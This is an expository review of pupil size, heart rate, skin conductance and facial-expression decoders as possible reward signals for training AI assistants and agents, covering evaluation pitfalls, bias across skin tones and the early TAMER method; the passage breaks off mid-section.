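In 1960 Eckhard Hess and James Polt reported that pupils widened at pleasant pictures and narrowed at unpleasant ones. Such a response would make pupil size close to an ideal reward signal, but this early research used as few as five people and five pictures, without statistical tests, and other researchers had trouble repeating it.

*The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation* (Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues, 2008) describes a more careful test. The researchers showed 27 students 96 pictures of people, one third pleasant, one third neutral and one third unpleasant, for six seconds each. The pleasant and unpleasant sets had been independently rated as about equally arousing. The researchers converted the pictures to grey and matched the three sets for brightness. They filled in the gaps that blinks left in the recordings and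 subtracted each person's average pupil size in the second before the picture. They then averaged the change from two to six seconds after the picture appeared, because the first two seconds mostly showed the reaction to light.

People's pupils were larger when they viewed pleasant or unpleasant pictures than when they viewed neutral ones, with no statistically reliable difference between pleasant and unpleasant. Skin conductance followed the same pattern. Among the pleasant pictures, only the more arousing ones produced larger responses than the neutral pictures on either measure. This is discouraging for using these signals to train most software, because a well-phrased email excites people even less than a mildly pleasant photograph.

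Brightness still strongly influenced pupil size because, although the three sets were matched for brightness, individual pictures within each set varied. The published statistics imply that brightness accounted for about 41% of the picture-to-picture variation in pupil size that the other measures left unexplained, while skin conductance accounted for about 10%.

Other studies disagree about whether valence has a separate effect. *The Time Course of the Pupillary Response to Auditory Emotions* (2025) summarises findings that mostly point to arousal, but in some studies negative sounds produced larger or longer dilations. Earlier studies found that pupils dilated in response to material that researchers had classified in advance as positive or negative. McCulloch, Dalmaijer and colleagues point out in *Differences in pupil size during self-reported experiences of disgust, sadness, fear, anger*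 that this leaves open how pupil size relates to the specific emotions people report. Even if negative material widens the pupil slightly more, a strong positive reaction would produce the same dilation as a weaker negative one.

A developer can't correct for light by simply subtracting its effect, because the amount that arousal adds to pupil size depends on brightness. In *The effects of emotional arousal on pupil size depend on luminance*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2024) played unpleasant and neutral sounds while the screen moved through ten levels of brightness from 0.9 to 233 cd/m². They then did similar experiments with pictures. Each experiment had 28 to 30 people. Unpleasant material widened the pupil mainly when the screen was darker than 20 cd/m², while the group's earlier work on mental arithmetic had found effects up to about 37 cd/m². A white page on an ordinary monitor is far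 brighter than either. A sizeable number of people showed no pupil response to the emotional material at any brightness, so a system that applied one rule to everybody would classify them as indifferent, whatever they felt.

### The link to noradrenaline

Many researchers use pupil size to infer activity in the locus coeruleus, a tiny cluster of cells in the brainstem. These cells are the brain's main source of noradrenaline, a chemical that helps regulate arousal and attention, and they fire in bursts in response to new, painful or important events. If the pupil followed those bursts closely, an eye tracker could show when something in an answer struck the reader, which would help with credit assignment.

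There is good evidence that pupil size is connected to the firing of cells in the locus coeruleus. In macaques, these cells tend to fire about 335 milliseconds before the pupil widens, according to *Neuromodulatory Correlates of Pupil Dilation*. But the connection is loose. Megemont, McBurney-Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity*, recorded individual cells in mice along with the pupil. More firing led to wider pupils on average, but very different amounts of firing came before dilations of similar size. Only the largest dilations, less than 10% of the total, reliably indicated how much the cells had fired. When the researchers stimulated the cells directly with light, the same stimulation produced different dilations in different sessions, sometimes only hours apart.

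Newer studies also suggest that pupil size is an unreliable measure of activity in the locus coeruleus. Thompson, Joshi and Gold (2026), in *Limitations of pupil diameter as a proxy for modes of locus coeruleus*, studied how resting activity relates to responses to events, both in the pupil and in the locus coeruleus of awake monkeys. Neither relationship predicted the other. Riley, De Rosa and Anderson (2026), in *Pupil size and pupil change correlate with distinct cortical neurochemical systems*, scanned the brains of 89 adults as they reacted to occasional odd images. The scans detected responses in the locus coeruleus only in younger adults, and those responses did not predict how much each person's pupils widened. This is weaker evidence than the animal recordings, because the locus coeruleus is only a few millimetres across and difficult to scan.

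*Pupillary Hippus as a Biomarker* explains that in mice, quick pupil dilations follow noradrenaline activity, while longer ones, such as those during running, accompany acetylcholine activity. The speed of a pupil's change may therefore be more useful to a developer than its size. For a single reader at a single moment, though, only an unusually large dilation deserves much weight, while smaller ones become informative when averaged over many readers of the same passage.

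### Heart rate

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltages through electrodes on the chest or arms. Each beat produces a sharp spike, and software measures the time between spikes. Smartwatches instead use photoplethysmography (PPG). They shine light into the skin and measure how much comes back, which falls slightly with each pulse of blood. The PPG wave has a rounded peak, so beats can be timed less exactly, and moving the arm can distort the wave.

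Without input from nerves, a young adult's heart would beat about 100 times a minute. At rest, the parasympathetic branch slows it to perhaps 60 to 80. This branch can delay the next beat, while sympathetic nerves take several seconds to speed the heart up. The two branches can be active at once, so a strong reaction may leave the heart rate steady.

When people sit and look at pictures, their hearts usually slow down, even when the pictures are unpleasant. In the experiment by Bradley and colleagues, heart rate fell by 1.76 beats per minute during unpleasant pictures, compared with 0.87 during pleasant ones and 0.81 during neutral ones. *Evaluating multimodal physiological signals for fear detection* (2025) also found longer gaps between beats when people viewed frightening images than when they viewed neutral ones. But the heart usually speeds up when someone has to act on a threat, by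 giving a speech or swerving a car. Heart rate therefore has to be interpreted differently for a person reading a chatbot's answer than for one playing a game.

Heart rate was the only one of the three signals in that experiment that separated unpleasant pictures from pleasant ones, but the difference was too small to measure valence reliably from a single picture. At 75 beats per minute, a drop of 0.9 beats per minute lengthens the gap between beats by about 10 milliseconds. If a person's gaps varied independently with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the average over the roughly eight beats in six seconds would be uncertain by 40/√8, or 14 milliseconds. This noise is larger than the effect, which the researchers could detect only by averaging over dozens of pictures and people.

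### Variability and the shape of the pulse

The natural variation between beats is informative in its own right. The usual measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

RMSSD = √[ Σ (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² / (N − 1) ]

RRᵢ is the gap before beat i, in milliseconds, and N is the number of gaps. For five gaps of 800, 830, 810, 850 and 820 milliseconds, the successive differences are 30, −20, 40 and −30. Their squares are 900, 400, 1,600 and 900, which add up to 3,800. Dividing by four gives 950, and the square root is 30.8 milliseconds. The average gap is 822 milliseconds, which corresponds to 73 beats per minute.

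RMSSD mainly reflects the parasympathetic branch, because only that branch acts fast enough to change the heart's timing from one beat to the next. It tends to fall under stress. It also depends on breathing, because the heart speeds up as a person inhales and slows as they exhale. *A method to quantify autonomic nervous system function in healthy, able-bodied individuals* therefore records respiration alongside the ECG it uses to calculate RMSSD. Sighing or reading aloud will change a user's RMSSD even if their opinion stays the same.

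Small timing errors can greatly affect RMSSD. If a sensor registers the third of those gaps as ending 100 milliseconds late, the gaps become 800, 830, 910, 750 and 820. The average heart rate stays the same, but RMSSD rises from 30.8 to 97.2 milliseconds, and a tense person appears relaxed. Researchers usually want at least a minute of clean beats, and preferably five. That is suitable for comparing long sessions, but an assistant may give several answers in that time, and RMSSD cannot separate a person's reactions to them.

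The height of the PPG wave changes faster. Under stress, sympathetic nerves tighten the small arteries of the fingers, so each heartbeat delivers less blood and the wave's height from trough to peak, called the pulse amplitude, shrinks. Researchers have used pulse amplitude as a reward for training agents. It has no natural unit, and a tight strap, a raised hand or a cold room also reduces it, so a developer can compare it only with the same person's recent baseline on the same sensor. Cold fingers are a particular problem because the body tightens those same arteries to save heat.

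### A pulse from ordinary video

In 2008 Wim Verkruysse, Lars Svaasand and Stuart Nelson showed that an ordinary digital camera can detect a person's pulse from more than a metre away in normal room light. Blood absorbs green light well, so the face reflects slightly less of it with each heartbeat. The change is far too faint to see, and often smaller than one step on the camera's brightness scale.

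To measure the pulse from video, software finds the face and averages the red, green and blue values over the forehead and cheeks in each frame, producing three signals that vary over time. Movement and changes in lighting affect all three colours, while the pulse mostly affects green, so combining the signals can cancel much of the disturbance. Ming-Zher Poh, Daniel McDuff and Rosalind Picard did this in 2010 with a webcam and a statistical method that separates mixed signals into independent sources. A filter then removes anything slower than about 42 or faster than about 240 cycles a minute, and the strongest remaining rhythm gives the heart rate.

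The length of the recording limits the precision of a heart rate estimate. A simple frequency analysis cannot separate rhythms that differ by less than 60/T beats per minute, where T is the length in seconds. Ten seconds of video is enough to separate heart rates 6 beats per minute apart, and thirty seconds is enough for 2. Separating heart rates 0.9 beats per minute apart, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures, would take more than a minute. Timing individual beats can improve on this, but a camera that takes 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds between frames, about the same as the RMSSD in the example above. Webcam estimates of heart rate variability therefore need a clear signal and careful interpolation between frames.

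Talking, turning the head and video compression all damage the camera's pulse signal, and its quality varies with skin tone. A colourful video also casts changing light on the viewer's face, so part of what the camera records may be the AI system's own output. For example, steady cuts between scenes at 72 a minute could be mistaken for a pulse of 72 beats a minute.

### Skin conductance

Sweat conducts electricity, so researchers measure sweating by putting two electrodes on the fingers or palm, applying a small constant voltage and recording how easily current flows, in microsiemens. The palms have many sweat glands that respond to excitement. Wrist sensors are more convenient, but the wrist has fewer of these glands and its sweating depends more on temperature.

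A skin conductance recording combines a level that drifts over minutes, as the skin becomes moister or the person calms down, with brief rises called skin conductance responses. Each response is caused by a burst of activity in the sympathetic nerves. It usually starts one to three seconds after the stimulus, takes another one to three seconds to peak, and fades over several more. Van de Weijer, Nyström and Niehorster note in *Estimating physiological arousal with pupil size and skin conductance* that the pupil reacts in about 300 milliseconds. Someone reading 240 words a minute reads four words a second, so when a skin conductance response starts, what triggered it is probably 4 to 12 words back, which is precise enough to identify a sentence but seldom a word.

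If something else happens before the first response has faded, the two overlap. A common way to separate them is to assume that every burst of nerve activity produces a response of the same shape, which can be larger or smaller:

conductance(t) = level(t) + Σ aᵢ · h(t − tᵢ), with h(t) = e^(−t/2) − e^(−t/0.7)

Here tᵢ is the moment when response i begins, aᵢ is its strength, and h is the shared shape, which is zero before t = 0. With these typical values, h peaks after 1.1 seconds and is still at 13% of its peak after six seconds. Software searches for the combination of bursts and slowly changing baseline that best reproduces the recording. It usually favours solutions with few bursts and doesn't allow negative bursts.

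Suppose two equally strong bursts occur three seconds apart. The simplest measurement takes the rise from the lowest point before each peak to the peak. The second response starts while the first is still falling, so its measured rise is only 79% of its true size. If an assistant's first two sentences excited the reader equally, the second would get less credit. Separating the responses corrects this, provided the assumed shape fits the person. If someone's sweat responses fade more slowly than the assumed shape does, the software may add bursts that didn't happen to account for the leftover conductance.

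Heat, movement, coughing and deep breaths can all cause sweating or a signal that looks like it, so laboratories try hard to exclude them. *Autonomic arousal to emojis* (2025) tested people only between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., in a quiet room at a comfortable temperature, with gel under the electrodes. Someone using a chatbot on a train in summer has none of these controls. Some people produce few measurable responses even in a laboratory, so a system should compare each person's responses with their own at other times rather than rank people by how much they sweat.

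### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

None of these signals measures valence well on its own, but a combination might do better. If anger, fear and joy each had their own pattern across the heart, skin and blood vessels, a decoder could identify the emotion and then infer whether it was pleasant.

Ekman, Robert Levenson and Friesen offered early evidence in 1983 that different emotions affect the body differently. They asked actors and scientists to form emotional expressions, muscle by muscle, or to relive emotional experiences. When people made the faces, anger, fear and sadness raised the heart rate more than happiness, disgust and surprise did, and the fingers warmed more in anger than in fear.

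In *Autonomic Nervous System Activity in Emotion* (2010), Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 publications and concluded that emotions differ considerably in their bodily patterns when researchers distinguish subtypes of each emotion. For instance, disgust at dirt or rotten food tended to go with a faster heart rate, and disgust at injuries with a slower one. Sadness with crying activated the body, while sadness without crying tended to have the opposite effect. A study that combined both kinds of disgust could find no average change in heart rate because the opposite changes cancelled out.

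Erika Siegel and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, statistically analyzed 202 laboratory studies and reached the opposite conclusion. About 59% of the bodily measurements rose on average during emotions, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied a lot between studies, and the method used to induce the emotion, such as a film or a memory, explained little of that variation. The emotions looked even more alike after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Barrett was one of the researchers, and the findings fit her view that each emotion is a varied collection of responses to different situations.

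Defenders of distinct patterns can reply that Siegel's team sorted studies by broad labels, so the variation within "disgust" may be Kreibig's subtypes under one name. This is a fair objection to the claim that the body's responses have no order, but it doesn't show that an emotion can be read from the body alone. If a slower heart can't be interpreted without knowing whether the person is looking at an injury, much of the information comes from the situation. Kreibig's review, like most experiments on faces, also starts from a known emotion, whereas a decoder has to infer an unknown one.

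Comparing an emotion only with a neutral state can make it look easier to detect than it is. The 2025 study of fear found large differences in pupil size and heart rate between frightening and neutral images. A decoder trained on those data might detect fear well in similar tests but classify a user's excitement as fear, because the training data included no examples of excitement. A fairer test would include equally arousing pleasant material, as Bradley and colleagues did.

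An AI system has one advantage over a decoder that measures only the body, because it also has a record of its own actions. After braking hard, a driving agent can check whether the passenger's response was stronger than that passenger's usual response to hard braking, so it does not need a universal pattern for fear. The meta-analysis gives little reason to expect that a decoder built for braking would also work for jokes or medical advice.

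### How far the signals agree

If pupils, hearts and sweat glands all responded to one level of arousal, their responses would rise and fall together. Bradley and colleagues found some support for this prediction. Across their 96 pictures, those that produced larger sweat responses also produced wider pupils, even after the researchers removed the effect of brightness. Heart rate was not related to pupil size.

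The signals agree much less on single occasions. *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance* (2018) recorded all three as people looked at emotional faces, and compared them trial by trial. The median correlation between pupil size and heart rate was 0.067, so either one accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in the other. The pupil response was about a third larger in trials with higher heart rates than in those with lower heart rates. Skin conductance showed no relationship with pupil size, but that comparison included only seven people, too few to rule out a modest one.

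The two experiments conflict on which signals go together, and differences between faces and more varied pictures may explain part of that. Averaging explains why agreement can look so much better in one than in the other. Bradley and colleagues averaged each picture's effect over 27 people before comparing signals. Suppose that two signals share a common response to a picture and that everything else in them is independent noise. If they correlate at r for one person on one trial, then after averaging over n people they will correlate at

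r_n = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.067 and n = 27, the result is 0.66. Two signals that appear almost unrelated for one user could therefore agree well, across many users, on which of a company's answers those users found exciting. A personal assistant learning from one person would have to wait until similar situations had come up many times.

Agreement between sensors also doesn't prove that someone felt an emotion. A deep breath can change the pupil, speed up the heart and set off a sweat response within a few seconds. A system that treated agreement among all three signals as strong evidence of emotion could therefore mistake a sigh for an emotional reaction. Recording breathing and movement as well would let a developer discard many of these cases, and may be more useful than adding another measure of arousal.

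The table compares the signals as they work under good conditions, with typical delays.

| Signal | Sensor | Delay after an event | What moves it | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Infrared eye tracker | Begins within about 0.3 seconds; often peaks at 0.5–2 seconds | Light, viewing distance, attention, effort, arousal, breathing | Whether the person is pleased, upset or thinking hard |
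| Heart rate | ECG, PPG or video of the face | Slows within a beat or two; speeds up over several seconds | Movement, posture, speech, breathing, attention, emotion | Which branch of the nervous system caused the change, and usually whether the feeling was pleasant |
| Heart rate variability (RMSSD) | ECG or a clean PPG recording | Needs a minute or more of beats | Breathing, stress, effort, age, fitness, errors in timing | Which event during the recording mattered |
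| Pulse amplitude | PPG | A few seconds | Arousal, cold, strap pressure, height of the hand | Whether the person is stressed or has cold hands |
| Skin conductance | Two electrodes on the fingers or palm | Begins after 1–3 seconds; peaks 1–3 seconds later | Arousal, heat, deep breaths, movement | Whether the feeling was pleasant, and which of several recent events caused it |

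## How well machines decode internal states from recorded signals

Software can combine dozens of weak features of a recording and learn which of them accompany stress or pleasure. In fair tests, decoders that use wearable sensors detect stress and arousal better than chance, but they are only slightly better than chance at detecting whether someone likes what they are watching. Decoders that read faces match the judgements of human observers well, but those judgements may differ from what the person felt.

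### Building and testing a decoder

WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection), a public dataset from 2018, illustrates the usual steps. To induce different states, researchers had 15 people read neutral material, watch funny clips, and give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Sensors on the chest and wrist recorded skin conductance, pulse and other signals. Recordings are labeled by task, so everything recorded during the speech and arithmetic counts as "stress". Developers cut the recordings into windows, often 60 seconds long, and calculate features such as the number and height of skin conductance responses. They then train a classifier to predict the label from the features.

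To estimate how well the decoder would work for a new user, developers train it on 14 people, test it on the fifteenth, and repeat until each person has been left out once. A simpler method tests it on a random selection of windows from everyone, so the same people appear in both training and testing. Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, compared the two methods using wrist skin conductance from WESAD. The decoder's F1 score, averaged over three states (neutral, stressed and amused), was 0.997 out of 1 on random windows and 0.579 on people left out of training.

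Part of the gap comes from overlap between windows. A new window began every quarter of a second, so neighbouring windows shared 99.6% of their data. The rest comes from patterns specific to each person's recording. Skin conductance has a different level in each person and drifts slowly, so a decoder can identify the person and the approximate time in the session, then reproduce the label from that part of the session. This works only for people whose data was used in training.

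Many researchers have made the same error with DEAP, the best-known dataset for arousal and valence. It contains recordings of brain waves, skin conductance and other signals from 32 people who watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated each from 1 to 9. Most studies split the ratings at 5 into high and low. With this split, a program that always answers "high valence" is right 56.5% of the time, according to *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025).

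Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, reviewed 101 studies that used brain recordings from the DEAP dataset and found serious errors in about 87% of them. They then reproduced the most common error. With one undivided recording per video, their decoder classified valence with about 53% accuracy. When they cut each recording into six pieces and spread the pieces across the training and test data, accuracy rose above 90%, and with sixty pieces it approached 100%. When they kept all the pieces from a video together, accuracy stayed at about 52%. They saw similar inflation with electrodes attached to a watermelon and labels assigned at random.

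Skin conductance also drifts, so studies that use it are prone to the same mistake. *Multiscale Temporal-Spectral-Spatial EEG Learning With Modality-Specific and Modality-Invariant Representations for Emotion Recognition* (2026) still tests on one-second windows drawn at random from each person's recordings.

### Stress, arousal and liking from wearable sensors

*Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) reports that published accuracies for detecting stress from skin conductance alone in the WESAD dataset range from 65.9% to 98.6%. The two extremes are hard to compare because the lowest is for distinguishing three states and the highest is for only two. The study with the highest accuracy also used data from the test participants to scale its features and choose its settings.

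Liu and Ning therefore ran their own comparison on five datasets, always testing on people left out of training. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, scored 0.74 on WESAD and averaged 0.44 across the five datasets, slightly ahead of the best neural networks. But when the researchers trained it on the other four datasets and tested it on WESAD, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.20. Learning to detect stress at the wheel or in an office apparently helps little with detecting stress in front of a panel. A neural network regained almost all of the accuracy it had lost after further training on labelled data from other people in the target dataset. A developer who wants to decode reactions to a chatbot will therefore probably need to collect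 labelled examples of such reactions.

More data has helped somewhat. Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, collected about 23,000 hours of skin conductance recordings from 731 people in 29 datasets. They used 20 of the datasets to train UME, the first foundation model (a general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks) for this signal. Training needed no emotion labels. Software made two distorted copies of each 60-second window of recording, for example by imitating a loose sensor, and the network learned to represent the two copies similarly and other windows differently. The researchers then adapted the network to particular tasks using a small amount of labelled data.

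The table shows UME's results on people who were not in its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and the guessing column shows the best score from simple strategies such as always choosing the more common class.

| Task | Setting | Guessing | UME after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort or relaxation | Laboratory | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| High or low self-reported arousal (WESAD) | Laboratory | 0.58 | 0.70 |
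| High or low liking of a video | Laboratory | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| High or low self-reported arousal during a video | Laboratory | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Stress or calm | Daily life | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Liking is the closest of these to what a reward requires, but its score is only one standard error (0.12) above guessing. For valence, UME reached 0.69 on WESAD after training on earlier data from the same people. No method beat guessing on valence for new people, so the main results leave that task out.

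UME also did about as well as much larger general models. Before adaptation, it did about as well as features that experts designed by hand. Alchieri and colleagues conclude that all these methods are probably close to the limit of what skin conductance can reveal about these labels.

### Correcting for a person's own baseline

The usual correction expresses each measurement relative to the same person's average and spread:

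z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A skin conductance of 6 microsiemens is four standard deviations above average for someone who averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, but one standard deviation below average for someone who averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2.

Chai and colleagues raised the WESAD score from 0.579 to 0.696 by normalizing each new person's signals with that person's own average and spread instead of the training group's. But they calculated these values from the person's whole recording, including parts made after the moment the decoder was judging, which a device cannot do when someone first puts it on. On a second dataset of 26 people, this normalization raised the score of the same kind of network only from 0.532 to 0.547 and slightly lowered the score of a network without the same preliminary training. Researchers stated which data they had used for this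 step in only 5 of 50 published WESAD studies, so readers often can't tell whether a score applies to a new user.

A product could record a few quiet minutes first and update the baseline as it goes. Alchieri and colleagues chose not to rescale their data because a new user has no baseline and a stored baseline goes out of date. Another drawback for training is that the correction removes a person's overall level, so someone who disliked every answer in a session would look neutral on average. Corrected signals are therefore better for comparing answers within a session than for measuring whether the user was satisfied.

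### More sensors, and life outside the laboratory

Adding a second wearable signal does not reliably improve decoding. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 types of model on 19 datasets using skin conductance, the optical pulse signal (PPG) or both. For arousal, the best F1 scores on each dataset average 0.70 with skin conductance, 0.66 with the pulse and 0.68 with both. For valence, the averages are 0.66, 0.64 and 0.65. Both signals mainly reflect arousal, so the second adds little new information, and the extra features give a model more chances to learn coincidences in a small dataset. Combining them did help on some datasets, such as WESAD, where it raised the best arousal score from 0.83 to 0.91.

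WESAD is unusual in the same benchmark. Its best valence score was 0.98, compared with 0.62 for hospital nurses during their working week and 0.41 for students over a 13-week course. *DeepFeature* (2025), which uses a language model to design features, scored 80 on WESAD and 55 on a second dataset, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

Scores are not always lower in daily life. In another of the 19 datasets, 88 people wore wristbands for five days, and the best scores were 0.81 for arousal and 0.94 for valence. Uneven classes may partly explain these scores. If 80% of the moments are pleasant, a program that always answers "pleasant" earns an F1 score of 0.89 for that class. UME's balanced accuracy of 0.60 for stress in daily life is easier to interpret, because that measure does not reward such a program. The 0.60 is well below UME's 0.74 for mental effort in the laboratory, though the two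 tasks also differ in other ways. Outside the laboratory, movement and heat disturb the signals, and no experimenter is trying to provoke strong feelings.

### Faces in films and online videos

Researchers often test face decoders on DFEW, a collection of 16,372 video clips with natural lighting and camera angles. *OpenAHBU* (2026), which describes a toolkit for analysing behaviour, reports that the clips come from more than 1,500 films. The faces therefore belong mostly to actors, whose expressions can be a poor guide to how people react when a computer frustrates them. Ten people labelled each clip with one of seven categories, such as happy, angry or neutral, and the majority choice became the correct answer.

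*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, lists an accuracy of 53.5% for a 2015 model and 74.4% for one from 2023. In *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026), Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, an open model that handles images and text. Its accuracy was 58.1% without special training and 75.4% after training on DFEW, only one percentage point above the specialised 2023 model.

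Disagreement among the people who labelled the clips may explain the slow progress. The trained model's average accuracy across the seven categories was 82% on clips where all ten people agreed and 52% where only six did. When its answer differed from the majority's, it often matched the label chosen by someone in the minority. Its answer matched at least one person's label on 91% of all clips.

Other multimodal language models (models that take in images as well as text) identify emotions from still photographs. In *ActFER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small one to zoom in on parts of a face, list the action units and then name the emotion. It was right on 73.9% of photographs from four standard collections. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate general-purpose model they tested, scored 61.6%, though it dates from 2025 and newer general-purpose models may do better.

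Averages like these hide large differences between emotions. ActFER's F1 score was 0.89 for happiness but 0.55 for disgust and 0.51 for contempt. A system that learned from such a decoder would detect delight more reliably than some forms of disapproval. ActFER's scores also varied between facial movements. On a set of faces it had not trained on, it scored 0.92 for parted lips and 0.32 for a dropped jaw, with an average of 0.58 over eight movements. *Facial-R1* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.73 on the same set for a model that had trained on part of it.

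Training needs a value at each moment more than it needs the name of an emotion. An annual contest provides this kind of test with Aff-Wild2, a set of online videos in which observers rated valence and arousal continuously. The score is the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²]

Here x is the decoder's estimate and y is the observers' rating. A perfect match scores 1. If the estimates follow every rise and fall but are always too high, the last term lowers the score. *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (2026) reports an average score of 0.62 for valence and arousal on the test videos. The system combined faces, voices and general behaviour, and scored higher than it did with any one of them alone. Voices and behaviour probably add more to facial data than pulse adds to skin conductance, because they carry different information from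 the face.

Valence can be harder to read than arousal, even from a face. A face-based system in *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) scored 0.51 for valence and 0.62 for arousal.

### Who gets misread

Average accuracy can hide a group for whom a decoder works badly. If a decoder is right 80% of the time for 90% of its users and 60% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 78%.

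Skin tone can affect optical pulse sensors because melanin absorbs much of the green light that most of them use, which weakens the signal. The effect varies by device. Brinnae Bent and colleagues tested six wearables on 53 people in 2020 and found no statistically significant difference in heart-rate accuracy between skin tones, though movement increased errors considerably. Measuring pulse with a camera is harder because the camera is further from the skin and depends on room light. Ewa Nowara, Daniel McDuff and Ashok Veeraraghavan pooled results from camera-based pulse measurement in the same year and found a marked drop in accuracy for the darkest skin type. Noise that leaves heart rate measurable can still ruin measurements of heart rate variability or pulse amplitude, so a sensor whose heart-rate readings are equally accurate across skin tones may still be unfair when a decoder uses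 those finer measures.

Face software can be biased even when it finds every face. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. Both gave Black players more negative emotion scores than white players. One rated Black players as angrier even when she compared players with similar smiles, and the other rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Current models may behave differently from those old programs, but such a bias can still arise in the same way. If the people who label the training pictures see more anger in Black faces, a decoder that matches their labels will score well and reproduce the bias. Used as a reward signal, it would register displeasure that Black users did not feel.

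Evidence on age and sex is thinner. Singh and colleagues trained models on one sex or age group and tested them on another. Arousal scores were low (about 0.50 to 0.56) whether the models were tested on the same sex or the opposite one. Valence scores were higher across groups than within them, which suggests that differences between datasets or methods mattered more than differences between men and women.

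### What the labels measure

The datasets use three kinds of label, so decoders trained on them have different targets. WESAD's task labels record what the researchers meant people to feel, DFEW's labels record what observers saw, and DEAP's labels record what participants reported. In Singh and colleagues' tests, models trained on labels taken from the task or stimulus scored at most 0.63 when predicting self-reports, compared with 0.87 when predicting experts' labels. A decoder can therefore be good at detecting stressful situations without being good at detecting whether people feel stressed.

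A decoder judged only by whether it agrees with what people say they feel can never score better than asking them. This limits self-report as a standard, though it seems the obvious one for a system that is supposed to satisfy its users.

Decoding a person's signals can be more useful than asking for ratings, because it can cover moments when nobody asks. A person who rates 1% of answers could leave usable signals during the other 99%. A decoder could also show which part of an answer caused a reaction, although the usual labels cannot confirm this. *MVP* (2025) notes that people in DEAP and a similar dataset gave one rating per video, after one or two minutes. A decoder that matches those ratings may still be wrong about individual seconds.

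A decoder may also be better than its score suggests, because ratings are noisy. The same person might give a video a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow. If the errors in the ratings have nothing to do with the signal, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between two ratings of the same experience. With a reliability of 0.64, a decoder that correlates at 0.40 with the ratings correlates at 0.50 with the opinion behind them. Training on many ratings averages out such noise, but if most people rate politely, the decoder learns to predict polite ratings.

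To show that a signal reveals something people do not report, researchers need a separate outcome to predict, such as whether users finish the task, undo the system's change or come back the next day. If adding the signal to people's ratings improves predictions of that outcome for new people, the signal contains information that the ratings lack. Developers can also skip emotion labels and train a decoder to predict events with known values, as Cui and colleagues did with the faces of people watching an agent play a game.

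### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate decoder gives mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's answers displease users. A decoder flags 80% of the displeasing answers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80% of the others alone (its specificity). Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displeasing | 80 | 20 | 100 |
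| Not displeasing | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms are right, or about 31%. This hypothetical decoder has a balanced accuracy of 0.80, higher than UME's on any task in the earlier table. With 70% sensitivity and specificity, 21% of alarms would be right.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If it triggers a short question such as "Did that help?", the assistant asks it after 260 answers instead of all 1,000 and still covers 80 of the 100 that displeased someone. If it triggers an automatic rewrite, the assistant usually changes an answer that the user was happy with.

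Several users' reactions to the same answer can make an alarm more trustworthy. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the answer was displeasing by 0.80/0.20, or 4. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9 after one alarm, 16 to 9 after two, and 64 to 9 after three, a probability of 88%. This assumes that an answer displeases either everyone or no one and that the decoder's errors are independent.

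The alarms can also work as a training penalty if false alarms are equally likely for every kind of answer. A style that displeases 10% of users then sets off alarms 26% of the time, and one that displeases 20% does so 32% of the time, so training still favours the better style. But suppose difficult explanations make people frown, and their false-alarm rate is 35% instead of 20%. A difficult explanation that displeases only 5% of users then sets off alarms 37% of the time, so training would favour an easy answer that displeases 20%.

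## Training agents on the reactions of people watching them

Agents have learned simple tasks from the faces of people watching them, mostly when those people exaggerated their expressions or stood to gain from the agent's success. Recent work with robots has focused on the narrower task of detecting mistakes, which works only if the people watching show that they noticed the mistake.

### From buttons to faces

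TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, trains an agent using only key presses from a person watching it, with one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns to predict what feedback each action would get in each situation, then takes the action with the best predicted feedback. The original version ignores later rewards because Knox and Stone reasoned that a person judging a move has already considered where it leads.

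Li and colleagues explain how TAMER handles delay. It assumes a probability density f for the time between an action and the key press that refers to it. If a time step began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it, that step's share of the credit is

c = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

Suppose a person's reaction is equally likely to come at any time from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an action, and the agent acts every 0.2 seconds. When the person presses a button, the newest step gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted to it yet, and each of the three steps before it gets a third. If several presses give credit to the same step, the agent adds up the shares and moves its prediction for that step towards the total. Agents can learn quickly this way. Li's team trained a TAMER agent to score 120 points in a version of Super Mario in 12 games, while a standard reinforcement learning agent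 needed about 500 games and a more structured one about 50.

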